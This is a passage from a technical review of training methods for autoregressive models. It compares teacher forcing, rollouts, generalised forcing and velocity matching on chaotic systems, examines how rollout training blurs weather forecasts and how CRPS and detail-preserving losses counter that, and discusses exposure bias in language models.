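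On both systems, the best results came from a range of intervals around the predictability time. On the Lorenz system, an LSTM (a recurrent network with gates that protect its memory) reproduced the attractor well with $\tau=30$ but poorly with $\tau=5$ or $\tau=200$. The predictability time also matched the best interval for a temperature record from Jena, Germany.

The best interval followed the Lyapunov exponent across several systems, which is better evidence than the fixed-horizon experiments that the exponent can guide the choice. But the systems also differ in other ways, and a range of intervals works well, so the formula is most useful as a starting point for a search.

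### Generalised teacher forcing

Sparse forcing lets errors and gradients grow between restarts. Hess, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Teacher Forcing for Learning Chaotic Dynamics*, instead make a small correction at every step. They took up an idea from 1992 and mixed the predicted state $z_t$ with the data-based state $\bar z_t$ before the next step:

$$\tilde z_t=(1-\alpha)\,z_t+\alpha\,\bar z_t .$$

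The input to each step can be a mix of the true state, with weight $\alpha$, and the model's prediction, with weight $1-\alpha$. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives teacher forcing, and $\alpha=0$ gives a free rollout. Because the prediction is scaled by $1-\alpha$ before it enters the next step, the mixing multiplies each Jacobian by $1-\alpha$ and the product of Jacobians over $n$ steps by $(1-\alpha)^n$.

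In the chaotic doubling system, every Jacobian is 2 and the product over twenty steps is about a million. With $\alpha=0.5$, each factor becomes $(1-0.5)\times2=1$, so the product stays at 1 for any number of steps. With $\alpha=0.25$ it still grows to about 3,300, and with $\alpha=0.75$ it shrinks to about one millionth. The mixing also keeps the rollout near the data. If the model adds an error of 0.0001 per step, $\alpha=0.5$ limits the total after twenty steps to 0.002, whereas a free rollout would no longer follow the trajectory at all.

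If $\sigma$ is the most that any single Jacobian can stretch a vector, then $\alpha=1-1/\sigma$ guarantees that the product stays bounded, but it can force the model far too strongly. Suppose the Jacobians alternate between 4 and 0.5. Then $\alpha=0.75$, and the product shrinks by a factor of eight every two steps, so the gradient soon vanishes. Replacing $\sigma$ with the geometric mean of the two Jacobians, $\sqrt2$, gives $\alpha\approx0.29$, and the product returns to the same size every two steps.

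Hess and colleagues likewise found the guaranteed value too cautious in practice. Their adaptive version starts with $\alpha=1$ and lowers it during training, but never below an average stretching rate estimated from the training data.

They compared the methods on recordings of a human heart (ECG) and brain (EEG), using the same network each time. The table gives medians over twenty training runs, and lower values are better.

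| | Generalised, α found by search | Generalised, adaptive α | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG, mismatch in visited states | 4.3 | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| ECG, 20-step forecast error | 0.0024 | 0.0024 | 0.005 |
| EEG, mismatch in visited states | 2.1 | 2.4 | 14 |
| EEG, 20-step forecast error | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.25 |

Generalised forcing reproduced the long-run behaviour better in both cases. But on the EEG, sparse forcing had less than half the forecast error of generalised forcing, so the better method depends on whether the user wants a short forecast or a realistic long simulation. The comparison slightly favours generalised forcing, because the researchers set the sparse interval by formula instead of tuning it. Generalised forcing gave smaller gains with another network design, whose internal state corresponds less directly to the observations.

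Generalised forcing trains the model on states that lie between its own predictions and the truth. In use, the model receives no correction towards the truth, so some exposure bias remains.

### Curricula

A curriculum starts with short rollouts and lengthens them as the model improves. The loss is smooth in the early stages, and the parameters should already be close to a good minimum by the time the horizon is long. Several weather models use such a schedule, and List and colleagues found it helpful on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. The decreasing $\alpha$ in adaptive generalised forcing has a similar effect, because the model's own predictions gradually replace the data as its input.

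Most schedules fix the timing in advance. Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues designed an algorithm that lengthens the horizon when progress stalls:

1. Train on single steps until the gradient is very small.
2. Add one step to the horizon and train briefly at the same learning rate.
3. If the validation loss improves, continue with the longer horizon until the gradient is small again.
4. If it doesn't, go back to the earlier parameters, lower the learning rate and try again.

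A small gradient can mean that training has reached a minimum, or that it is crossing a flat region beyond which the loss is lower. A longer horizon makes the gradient larger, which helps training leave the flat region. Near a minimum, the larger gradient would make the updates too big, so the algorithm reduces the learning rate. It chooses the reduction by fitting a curve to earlier gradients, using a straight line for the limit cycle and an exponential for the other systems.

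Given the same training time, the algorithm outperformed the best fixed horizon on the limit cycle. On the more chaotic systems, it did worse than the best fixed horizon but better than one-step training. This comparison favours the fixed horizon, because finding the best one requires a search. However, the researchers tuned the training time, the initial learning rate and the threshold for a small gradient in the algorithm's favour, and they considered the results too fragile for the main text. The algorithm is therefore a reasonable first attempt on a new problem, but there is little evidence that it can replace a search.

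A curriculum can change the mix of true and predicted inputs instead of the horizon, as scheduled sampling does. *Flipped Classroom* (Teutsch and Mäder, 2022) found that in forecasting, scheduled sampling can make training stop too early, even with carefully chosen settings. The paper's own schedules consistently did better than earlier strategies on data from six chaotic systems. In the best case, the error was 81% lower than with teacher forcing alone or with training entirely on the model's own outputs.

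### Velocity matching

Farenga and Manzoni argue that accurate long forecasts don't require long rollouts in training. They train a model to predict the state's rate of change and never roll it out during training.

One-step training can already work this way. Many networks predict a change and add it to the current state, which is an explicit Euler step. Training then compares the network's velocity at $x(k)$ with the average velocity over the next interval,

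$$v_k=\frac{x(k+1)-x(k)}{\Delta t}.$$

This comparison is slightly wrong even with perfect data, because $v_k$ describes the whole interval but $x(k)$ is the state at its start. Velocity matching keeps the same target and changes the input:

1. Choose two neighbouring recorded states at random and compute $v_k$.
2. Choose a random time $s$ between 0 and $\Delta t$.
3. Move along the straight line between the two states to the point $x(k)+s\,v_k$.
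4. Train the network's velocity at that point to match $v_k$.

Each example needs one evaluation of the network, so training takes about as much compute as one-step training.

A Taylor expansion explains the gain in accuracy. If $f$ is the true velocity and $J$ its Jacobian, both evaluated at $x(k)$, then $v_k=f+\tfrac{\Delta t}{2}Jf$ plus terms of order $\Delta t^2$. One-step training fits the network's velocity at $x(k)$ to $v_k$, which leaves an error proportional to $\Delta t$. In velocity matching, the network's input lies on average halfway along the line, where the true velocity is also $f+\tfrac{\Delta t}{2}Jf$ to the same accuracy, so the terms in $\Delta t$ cancel. Farenga and Manzoni prove that, for small steps, the velocity matching loss differs from the ideal loss, which would use the true velocities, by at most a multiple of $\Delta t^2$. Their bound for one-step training with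 Euler is proportional to $\Delta t$.

For the system $dx/dt=-x$, with exact data at intervals of 0.1, one-step training learns a rate of $-0.952$ and velocity matching learns $-0.998$. Halving the interval halves the one-step error, from 4.8% to 2.5%, but cuts the velocity-matching error to a quarter, from 0.17% to 0.04%.

The more accurate rate does not always give the better forecast. The next table shows the predicted state at time 1, starting from a state of 1, for the two rates learned at intervals of 0.1.

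| | One-step training | Velocity matching | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast with Euler steps of 0.1 | 0.368 | 0.349 | 0.368 |
| Forecast with an accurate integrator | 0.386 | 0.368 | 0.368 |

As in the earlier Euler example, one-step training learns a wrong rate that gives perfect forecasts only with the integrator and step size used in training. Velocity matching learns nearly the right rate, so the forecast still contains Euler's integration error.

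### Benchmarks against one-step training and rollouts

Farenga and Manzoni compared the methods on three small systems and three partial differential equations. For each problem, every method used the same network and the same number of updates. The curriculum lengthened the rollout from 1 to 50 steps. The table gives the relative error over twice the time span used in training, averaged over three runs.

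| | One-step | Rollout, 5 steps | Curriculum | Velocity matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating rigid body | 0.151 | 0.140 | 0.134 | 0.026 |
| Stuart–Landau oscillator | 0.801 | 0.827 | 0.835 | 0.019 |
| Particle in a landscape of wells | 0.436 | 0.424 | 0.425 | 0.026 |
| Burgers equation | 0.027 | 0.051 | 0.082 | 0.005 |
| Fisher–KPP equation | 0.0016 | 0.0014 | 0.0012 | 0.0003 |
| Korteweg–de Vries equation | 0.191 | 1.14 | 0.366 | 0.066 |

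Velocity matching had the lowest error on every system, 3 to 42 times lower than one-step training. Longer rollouts hardly changed the results on the small systems, except that randomly varying the horizon roughly halved the error on the oscillator. Rollouts made the results worse on the Burgers and Korteweg–de Vries equations.

However, the test favours velocity matching, because the researchers trained the one-step and rollout models with Euler steps but tested all the models with more accurate integrators and smaller steps. On the small systems, the training step was 0.05 and the test step was 0.005 or 0.002. This corresponds to the bottom row of the table for $dx/dt=-x$, where one-step training does badly. In a separate experiment on the small systems, the rollout-trained models were most accurate with Euler at the training step, and their error rose sharply at other step sizes.

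The same mismatch can explain a more severe failure on the Lorenz system, whose trajectories spiral outwards around one of two points before crossing to the other. Near each point, the true growth rate is about 0.09 and the motion turns through about 10.2 radians per unit of time. A velocity that reproduces this motion exactly with Euler steps of 0.02 has a growth rate of $-0.94$, so with an accurate integrator its trajectories spiral inwards and stop. In the experiment, the models trained on single steps or rollouts collapsed in this way, while the velocity matching model reproduced the attractor.

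These results strongly support velocity matching for learning a continuous-time law that will be used with different step sizes. They are weaker evidence about forecasting at one fixed step, which is how most autoregressive models operate. Koehler and colleagues tested at a fixed step and found that rollout training helped most on the Korteweg–de Vries equation, the one on which it did worst in these results. Comparing velocity matching with rollouts trained through an accurate integrator would show how much of its advantage comes from avoiding the Euler method and how much from avoiding rollouts.

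The theory does not settle this either, because its bound on the squared trajectory error is the squared velocity error times a constant that grows exponentially with the forecast length. If the learned velocity changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, the constant is about 120 million after ten units of time. Farenga and Manzoni acknowledge that such bounds may become uninformative.

### Coarse, noisy and random data

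Velocity matching needs recorded states that are close together. In the earlier example with a true rate of $-20$ and steps of 0.2, it learns a rate of $-7.4$, compared with $-4.9$ for one-step training with Euler. Both rates are badly wrong, but the Euler model still predicts the recorded states exactly when run with the step size used in training. With an accurate integrator, the velocity matching model leaves 23% of the state after each step instead of the correct 1.8%.

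Coarse sampling is also a problem for moving patterns. If a wave travels further than its own width between two snapshots, the halfway point on the straight line between them contains two waves, each half the original height. The real system is never in such a state, so the network learns velocities for the wrong states.

Closer sampling makes measurement noise more harmful, because the velocity target is the difference between two readings divided by $\Delta t$. If each reading has an independent error of 0.01, the target has an error of about 1.4 at $\Delta t=0.01$ and about 2.8 at $\Delta t=0.005$. Averaging over many examples helps, but Farenga and Manzoni say that the effect of noisy observations remains largely unexplored.

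Random disturbances in the system can make velocity matching fail even when measurements are perfect. Take $x(t+1)=0.9\,x(t)+w(t)$ after it has settled into its long-run distribution. With enough data, one-step training finds the factor 0.9, but a linear model trained by velocity matching learns a velocity of zero and so predicts that every state will persist. This happens because the process rises through any given value as often as it falls through it, which makes the average velocity at points between the readings zero. Five steps ahead, the model's squared error is 0.82 of the variance of $x$, compared with 0.65 for the best forecast. The analysis of velocity matching assumes a deterministic system, where this problem doesn't arise.

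### Matching Jacobians and long-run statistics

A model can still reproduce the right kind of motion when a system is too chaotic for exact long forecasts, but a small velocity error does not guarantee that it will. In the Lorenz example, the true velocity and the velocity fitted with Euler are both zero at the centre of the spiral. Whether trajectories move away from the centre or collapse into it depends on the Jacobian of each velocity there.

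More recent work on reconstructing chaotic systems also trains on the Jacobian. According to Farenga and Manzoni, Park and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model with a small velocity error can still get the long-run statistics wrong, whereas a model that closely matches both the true dynamics and their Jacobian gets them right. Park's group added the difference between the true and learned Jacobians to the loss. Kang and colleagues extended this in 2026 by comparing Jacobians at randomly perturbed states.

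Both methods need the true Jacobian, which a simulator may supply but recorded data do not. The Jacobian is also large, with about a million entries at every training state if the state has 1,024 numbers.

Velocity matching penalises some Jacobian errors without needing the true Jacobian. Because it trains the network at points between recorded states, it penalises errors in how the velocity changes along the direction of motion. On the three small systems, its Jacobian error was 3 to 9 times lower than that of the other methods. It does not similarly penalise errors in how the velocity changes across the direction of motion, although chaotic stretching happens mainly there, since two points a moment apart on the same trajectory do not separate exponentially.

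A training loss could also compare the statistics of a long simulation with those of the data. Mikhaeil and colleagues and Hess and colleagues evaluate their networks this way, using the distribution of visited states and the power spectrum. As a training loss, these measures would not penalise a model for losing track of one particular trajectory. But they don't determine the dynamics by themselves, because a recording played backwards has the same distribution and power spectrum. Training would still need a short-range loss to fix the direction and timing of the motion. If the gradient of the statistics passed through the whole simulation, it would contain the same exploding product of Jacobians as the gradient of the rollout loss.

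## Weather models: accuracy at long range against lost detail

A weather forecast should match what the atmosphere actually does and contain realistic detail. These aims conflict once the atmosphere's path becomes uncertain, because blurring the forecast then lowers its expected squared error. Training on longer rollouts gives more weight to uncertain lead times (how far ahead a forecast looks), so it can improve long-range accuracy while removing detail.

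### One-step training, then short rollouts

Many global weather models predict the atmosphere six hours at a time. Their developers usually train them on single steps for most of the updates, then fine-tune them briefly on rollouts of increasing length. In *Learning to Advect*, Pereira, Gaudreault and colleagues (2026) trained PARADIS, a semi-Lagrangian model, this way. Such a model predicts the state at a point by tracing the air or wave arriving there back to where it came from.

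PARADIS first trained for 260,000 updates on single steps, then for 1,000 updates each on rollouts of 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 steps, with gradients passing through the whole rollout. The longest rollout covers three days. The learning rate was a hundred times lower for the rollouts, to preserve the model's one-step accuracy.

Fine-tuning on rollouts accounted for 2% of the updates but 14% of the compute, or 0.05 of 0.35 GPU-years. This roughly matches its share of model runs. For each example in the batch, the model runs 260,000 times before fine-tuning and 42,000 times during it. Pereira and colleagues did not compare training schedules, so PARADIS illustrates the recipe but does not show that it is the best one.

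*Forecasting Global Weather with Graph Neural Networks* (Keisler, 2022) is an early example of multi-step training. Keisler trained the model in three rounds, with rollouts of 4, 8 and 12 six-hour steps, over a total of 5.5 days on one GPU. Using four steps throughout gave only slightly worse results. Keisler expected diminishing returns from longer rollouts, citing work by Metz and colleagues on gradients in chaotic systems.

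*GraphCast* (2022) introduced a more accurate model that predicts the next state from the two most recent ones. Training begins with single-step predictions, then adds one step every 1,000 updates, up to 12. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) reports that GraphCast's developers found multi-step training improved forecasts at longer lead times.

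### Why squared error blurs a storm

The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible futures. Suppose that in five days a storm will be at either A or B, with equal probability. Let the true state be 1 where the storm is and 0 elsewhere. The table gives the squared error, summed over A and B.

| Forecast | Storm at A | Storm at B | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
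| Full storm at A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| No storm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half-strength storm at both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the storm is at B, forecasting it at A incurs a double penalty, for the missing storm at B and the false one at A. Forecasting no storm incurs only one penalty. The half-strength forecast has the lowest expected error, although the atmosphere will never be in that state.

If a storm is equally likely to be in any of ten places, the forecast that minimises squared error has a tenth of a storm at each. As the possible futures spread out, the storm disappears from this average. Training on absolute error does not solve the problem, because it favours the median forecast. With three or more equally likely places, the median has no storm anywhere.

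A storm's position six hours ahead has little uncertainty, so training on a single six-hour step blurs mainly the smallest features. When the resulting model runs for five days, it can still produce a distinct storm, though perhaps in the wrong place. A long rollout loss penalises a misplaced storm twice, once where it was forecast and once where it occurred, so training on that loss makes the model fade features whose positions are uncertain.

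Subich and colleagues calculate how much fading is best. Let the truth have a variance of 1, and let the forecast have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and a correlation of $\rho$ with the truth. The expected squared error is

$$\sigma^2+1-2\sigma\rho ,$$

which is lowest at $\sigma=\rho$. If $\rho=0.6$, a forecast with the correct amount of variation has an error of 0.8, while shrinking it to $\sigma=0.6$ lowers the error to 0.64. The root mean squared error (RMSE) falls by 11% without the forecast containing any new information.

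In tests by Pereira and colleagues on the weather of 2022, Aurora's ten-day RMSE for the height of the 500 hPa surface was only 11% lower than PARADIS's. Aurora's forecasts had also lost much more of their medium- and small-scale variation, so their lower RMSE is weak evidence that they contained better information about the weather. PARADIS also kept more fine detail than GraphCast, although both were trained on rollouts of up to 12 steps. The amount of blur therefore depends on the model and the loss as well as on the training horizon.

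The same formula applies separately to patterns of each size. Large weather systems stay predictable longer than small ones, so training on squared error removes small features first. Subich and colleagues tracked temperature patterns with a wavelength of about 400 km while a coarse version of GraphCast was training. The strength of these patterns in the forecasts soon fell to roughly the level the formula predicts from their correlation with the truth. When training moved on to rollouts, forecasts at longer lead times became smoother as these lengthened.

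In five-day forecasts by the full-resolution GraphCast, patterns with wavelengths of about 1,250 km had lost a quarter of their energy, and smaller ones had lost more. The model's grid points are only about 28 km apart at the equator.

RMSE alone cannot detect this loss of detail. *WeatherBench 2* (2023), a benchmark for learned weather models, includes the average of 50 forecasts from a conventional ensemble, a set of forecasts meant to cover the possible outcomes. It notes that this average is not a realistic forecast but often scores very well on measures designed for single forecasts. If the truth behaves like another member of the ensemble, the average has an RMSE about 29% lower than a typical member's.

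### FastNet: gains up to about seven steps

FastNet, from the Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute, provides a direct test of the training horizon. In *Technical overview and architecture of the FastNet Machine Learning weather prediction model*, Daub, Dunstan and colleagues (2025) trained one version at 1° resolution and another at 0.25°. After one-step training, they lengthened the rollouts one step at a time, to 12 steps at 1° and 7 at 0.25°, with one pass through the data at each new length.

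Daub and colleagues report the effect on temperature at 850 hPa, about 1.5 km above sea level. At 1° resolution, longer rollouts improved forecasts several days ahead but slightly worsened six-hour forecasts. The long-range gains stopped at seven to nine steps (the paper's descriptions differ), and the error at 72 hours then began to rise. They chose the seven-step model. At 0.25°, forecasts were still improving at seven steps, so this experiment did not find the best horizon for the finer model.

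The 1° forecasts also became more blurred. For patterns between 200 and 2,000 km across, the mismatch in strength between forecast and truth grew steadily with each added step, then much faster after about the point where the gains stopped. Daub and colleagues conclude that the forecasts had become too blurred to improve further.

Blur is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The 12-step loss includes the squared error at every lead time up to 72 hours, so minimising it should not produce blur that raises the error at all of them. Yet going from seven steps to twelve raised the error in 850 hPa temperature at 6, 24 and 72 hours, the only lead times in this range that the paper plots. This temperature is only one of 72 predicted variables, so the total loss may still have fallen. But training may instead have missed the minimum or overfitted the training years, and a caption in the paper suggests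 a failure in training. If so, the seven-step limit is at least partly due to the difficulty of training.

The useful horizon may also depend on the size of the time step. Daub and colleagues point out that ArchesWeather, which uses one-day steps, benefited from rollouts of up to four days. A four-day rollout covers more than twice as much time as seven FastNet steps, but applies the model only four times.

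### Relay fine-tuning to fifteen days

In *Searth Transformer*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained YanTian, a 1° model with six-hour steps, on far longer rollouts. Their method, which they call relay fine-tuning, is truncated backpropagation through time with four-step segments, so gradients reach back up to a day, further than in the pushforward trick or self-output fine-tuning.

The main measure is the anomaly correlation, which compares forecast and true departures from the seasonal average. Forecasters often consider a forecast useful while this correlation is above 0.6. The table shows how long forecasts of the 500 hPa height stayed above 0.6, along with training time on eight GPUs and peak memory.

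| Fine-tuning | Useful forecast | Training time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7 days | – | – |
| Full gradients, 20 steps | 9.7 days | 200 hours | 80 GB |
| Relay, 20 steps | 9.6 days | 3 hours | under 25 GB |
| Relay, 40 steps | 10.2 days | 5 hours | under 25 GB |
| Relay, 60 steps | 10.3 days | 8 hours | under 25 GB |

Cutting the gradients made little difference to accuracy at 20 steps and made much longer rollouts possible. Extending the rollouts from five days to ten produced most of the further gain. The longer rollouts slightly worsened forecasts at short lead times.

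Li and colleagues multiply time by memory to conclude that full gradients need more than 200 times the resources of stopped gradients. The memory saving follows directly from stopping the gradients, but the time saving does not, because both methods run the model 20 times per rollout and compute gradients for every step. Stopping the gradients saved 98% of the training time in this study, but only between a few per cent and about two fifths in the experiments by List and colleagues. Most of the difference in time must therefore have another cause, such as the number of training examples or how the software handled the larger memory load.

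The longer useful range may also come partly from blur, which can raise the anomaly correlation by removing features the model misplaces. If the average of an ideal ensemble has a correlation of 0.6 with the truth, its individual members have one of only 0.36. Li and colleagues evaluated YanTian with RMSE and the anomaly correlation, and blur can improve both.

### Scoring an ensemble

A probabilistic model avoids having to average the futures, because it can produce a different forecast each time it runs. Developers often train such models with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For an outcome $y$ and two independent forecasts $X$ and $X'$ from the model, it is

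$$\text{CRPS}=\mathbb E|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E|X-X'| ,$$

and lower values are better. The first term measures the error of the forecasts, and the second rewards them for differing from each other.

If half the forecasts in the storm example have a storm at place A and half do not, the first term is 0.5 and the second subtracts 0.25, giving a score of 0.25. If every forecast has a half-strength storm there, the score is 0.5, because the forecasts do not differ and the second term is zero. Always predicting a full storm at A also scores 0.5 on average. Distinct storms in different forecasts therefore score better than a blurred storm in all of them.

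However, developers usually apply this score to each location separately. If a model places storms at A and B independently, a quarter of its forecasts contain two storms and another quarter contain none, but it gets the same score as a model whose forecasts always contain exactly one storm.

This weakness affected an early version of Bris CRPS-FFT, an ensemble model from the Norwegian Meteorological Institute and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched Grid* (Nordhagen, Haugen and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, which uses a grid with points 2.5 km apart over the Nordic region and 31 km apart elsewhere. When the model was trained only on the location-by-location score, its rain showers broke up into small-scale noise. Adding the same score for wave patterns across the region made the showers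 more coherent.

### When the spread shrinks too fast

Nordhagen and colleagues also varied the training horizon, from one to six steps of six hours each, and tested forecasts up to 60 hours ahead. For rainfall and sea-level pressure, the CRPS improved with every added step, though after the third step the gains at short lead times were small. The CRPS was best with five steps for temperature near the ground and three for wind, but the RMSE kept improving as the rollouts lengthened.

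The two measures give different results because the forecasts became too similar to one another. For normally distributed errors, if the error of the ensemble's average falls by 5% while the ensemble's spread halves, the CRPS gets about 2% worse. A well-calibrated ensemble becomes overconfident after such a change.

Training on the CRPS can worsen the CRPS on new forecasts. Nordhagen and colleagues explain that the model makes smaller errors on its training data than on new weather, while its spread is similar on both, so a spread that suits the training errors is too small for new forecasts. Overfitting is plausible because they had only 2.3 years of high-resolution regional data for these tuning experiments. The best training lengths, three and five steps, may therefore change with more data.

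They also expect the six-step model to do better at longer lead times, because its score worsened most slowly as the forecasts went on. They stopped at six steps because they needed forecasts for only the next few days and because longer rollouts would have required more memory and compute.

### FGN with and without rollouts

If a probabilistic model always predicts the right distribution for the next state, sampling one step after another gives the right distribution at every lead time. Training on longer rollouts therefore helps only because real models are imperfect, as in the deterministic case.

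*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes FGN, a global model from Google DeepMind. Like the early version of Bris, FGN was trained with the CRPS computed separately at each location. To keep each forecast coherent, it feeds the same 32 random numbers into every part of the network at each step. Its final training stage used 8,000 updates on single steps, 4,000 on two steps, and 1,000 at each length from three to eight steps.

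To measure the effect of rollouts, they trained a smaller version that matched the earlier model GenCast in size and used the same 12-hour time step. They compared the two on many combinations of variable, altitude and lead time.

| Smaller FGN | Combinations where it matched or beat GenCast | Average improvement in CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| One-step training | 91% | 2.7% |
| Rollouts of up to 8 steps | 99.8% | 4.0% |

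Alet and colleagues conclude that rollout training is helpful but not essential. The gain is unlikely to come only from blur, because the CRPS penalises forecasts that all converge on the average. However, the rollout version also had an extra stage of training, which may explain part of the gain.

Rollout training also made the model more reliable. About 0.1% of forecasts from one-step FGN models became physically unrealistic by day 15, while the researchers found none after rollout training. The 0.1% rate is a practical problem for ensembles because, with 56 forecasts in each, as in their tests, about one ensemble in 18 would contain a failed forecast if the failures were independent.

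RMSE is a misleading way to judge individual forecasts from a model that produces distinct, plausible futures. Such a model will often put weather systems in the wrong place by day ten, and each misplaced system incurs the double penalty. In Pereira and colleagues' tests on 2022 data, one FGN forecast had a ten-day RMSE of 816 for the 500 hPa height field, compared with 815 for always predicting the seasonal average and 673 for Aurora.

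### A loss that preserves detail

Subich and colleagues show that even a model that gives a single forecast can avoid most of the blur. They first split the squared error by the size of the weather pattern. For each size, let $P_x$ and $P_y$ be the energy in the forecast and in the truth, and let $C$ be the correlation between them. The contribution to the squared error is

$$\big(\sqrt{P_x}-\sqrt{P_y}\big)^2+2\sqrt{P_xP_y}\,(1-C) .$$

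The first term penalises patterns of the wrong strength, and the second penalises patterns in the wrong place. But weakening uncertain patterns also reduces the second term. The modified loss prevents this by replacing $\sqrt{P_xP_y}$ with the larger of $P_x$ and $P_y$.

Suppose the truth has an energy of 1 and the correlation is 0.6. Under squared error, a forecast with the correct amplitude has a loss of 0.8, and one with 0.6 of that amplitude has a loss of 0.64, as before. Under the new loss, the first forecast still scores 0.8, but the second scores $0.16+0.8=0.96$. The best forecast now has the right amount of detail, even if some of it is in the wrong place.

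They fine-tuned the full-resolution GraphCast with this loss, first on single steps and then on rollouts of up to 12 steps. The table gives the effective resolution of long forecasts, which is the shortest wavelength at which patterns still have realistic strength.

| Model | Effective resolution | What goes wrong at smaller scales |
|---|---|---|
| Original GraphCast | 1,250 km | Too little detail |
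| New loss, single steps | 450 km | Too much detail |
| New loss, up to 12 steps | 160 km | Too much detail |

The original GraphCast had already trained on 12-step rollouts with squared error, so the change from 450 to 160 km does not show how rollouts affect a model that had never used them. The improvement from 1,250 to 160 km also combines two definitions of the limit, which is where patterns become too weak in the original model and too strong in the others. Still, the comparison shows that longer rollouts do not have to reduce detail. With squared error they made forecasts smoother, but with the new loss they mainly removed false small-scale noise, though medium-sized patterns were still slightly weakened.

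This experiment also gives some of the best evidence that tuning on rollouts does more than change how blurry forecasts are. Long forecasts correlated less with the truth at every scale after tuning on single steps alone than after tuning on rollouts. Neither version was heavily smoothed, so blur is unlikely to explain the difference.

The restored detail made the strength of storms more realistic. For tropical cyclones between June and September 2022, the original GraphCast and the version with 12-step tuning predicted position about equally well. The original made the storms too weak, and this error grew with lead time, while the tuned version kept them about as strong as in its training data.

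### Memory, compute and unequal budgets

Computing full gradients takes more memory as rollouts lengthen. PARADIS and YanTian save memory by recomputing some intermediate results instead of storing them, which takes extra time. For its five- and six-step rollouts, Bris had to split each copy of the model across eight GPUs instead of four, and used 256 GPUs in total. The finer version of FastNet also had to be split across GPUs for its rollouts.

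Compute can grow faster than the number of steps. In the fine-tuning by Subich and colleagues, each 12-step update in the last stage took about 19 times as much GPU time as a one-step update. Multi-step rollouts made up less than a quarter of the updates but used 18.5 of the 26.2 GPU-days. Fine-tuning the coarser FastNet took 76 hours, compared with 54 hours for the one-step training before it.

None of these studies compares training horizons at equal compute. In FastNet and Bris, training on longer rollouts starts from the model trained on shorter ones, so the models with longer horizons have also had more training. YanTian used the same number of weather sequences for each relay run, so the 60-step run took more than twice as long as the 20-step run. Some of the benefit of a longer horizon may therefore come from the extra training in all three. In FastNet, for example, the first round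 of two-step training slightly improved even the six-hour forecasts, which suggests that one-step training had stopped too early.

Extra training does not so easily explain why gains stop, since FastNet's coarser model got no better beyond about seven steps despite further passes through the data. However, the very low learning rate may have limited what it could learn. A fairer test would continue training two copies of the seven-step model for the same number of GPU-hours, one at seven steps and the other at twelve.

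## Language models: exposure bias and predicting several tokens

Language models learn mostly by teacher forcing, with log loss. A transformer, the usual design, processes all positions in a true text at once, so a text of 1,000 tokens supplies 1,000 one-step predictions in a single pass. Generating 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 passes, one after another. One-step training therefore saves far more time for language models than for weather models.

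In a rollout, a language model runs on its own output, sampling each token from its predicted probabilities. A tiny change in the parameters usually leaves the sampled token the same and occasionally switches it to another, so the sampling step has no useful derivative. Gradients from later errors can't pass back through it.

The other difficulty is that many different texts can be correct. Suppose the reference is "She took the bus because it was raining" and the model starts with "Because". The reference's second word is "took", but the model should continue with "it", since "Because took" is wrong. One acceptable deviation in text can make the rest of the reference useless as a target, whereas in weather forecasting the true next state is still a reasonable target after a small error.

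### Scheduled sampling

At each position, scheduled sampling feeds the model the true previous token with probability $\epsilon$, and otherwise a token sampled from the model. Bengio and colleagues lowered $\epsilon$ during training and did not pass gradients through the sampled tokens, so the method resembles the rollouts with stopped gradients. It improved image captions, and the team used it in a winning entry in a 2015 captioning contest.

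However, the target is always the reference token at that position. Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proved that this makes the objective inconsistent. Even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the model with the lowest loss does not generate text with the right distribution.

An example with two words shows why. Let the data contain only "New York" and "Los Angeles", equally often. If the model samples the first word itself, that word is unrelated to the city in the reference, so after "New" the target is "Angeles" half of the time. The probability of "York" after "New" that minimises the loss is

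$$\epsilon+\frac{1-\epsilon}{2}.$$

With teacher forcing ($\epsilon=1$) this is 1, as it should be. With $\epsilon=0.5$ it is 0.75, so a quarter of the model's output is "New Angeles" or "Los York". With $\epsilon=0$ it is 0.5, and the second word doesn't depend on the first. The best solution gets worse as the model trains more on its own output.

Later methods avoided comparing tokens position by position. In 2016, Lamb, Goyal and colleagues proposed professor forcing, in which a second network learns to distinguish the model's internal states on true text from its states on its own output, and the model learns to make them indistinguishable. Ranzato and colleagues had already proposed sequence-level training, which scores whole sequences. It starts with teacher forcing, then has the model generate the last few tokens and rewards it for the overlap between the complete output and a reference.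 The generated part grows during training, so the method is also a curriculum.

### Does accuracy fall as (1 − e)ⁿ?

All these methods assume that exposure bias does serious harm. The best-known argument that this harm is unavoidable, which Yann LeCun popularised in 2023, is that a model with an error rate of $e$ per token produces $n$ correct tokens with probability $(1-e)^n$. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) calculate in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that, at a 1% error rate, a 200-token text has about an 87% chance of containing a mistake.

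This formula leaves out exposure bias. It assumes the error rate stays at $e$ after a mistake, whereas exposure bias would raise it. It also assumes that errors are independent, that a single wrong token ruins the answer, and that the model can't correct itself.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reject the assumption that all tokens matter equally. They divide the text into $k$ key tokens, which depend on distant context or carry the argument, and $n-k$ others:

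$$P(\text{correct})\approx(1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}.$$

If each of 1,000 tokens has a 1% chance of being wrong, the probability that the whole text is correct is about 0.00004. If errors can occur only at 90 key tokens, the probability is 0.40, and with 20 key tokens it is 0.82. The paper also argues that errors cluster. A wrong synonym usually does no damage, but one wrong key token can lead the model to make a false claim and continue fluently from it.

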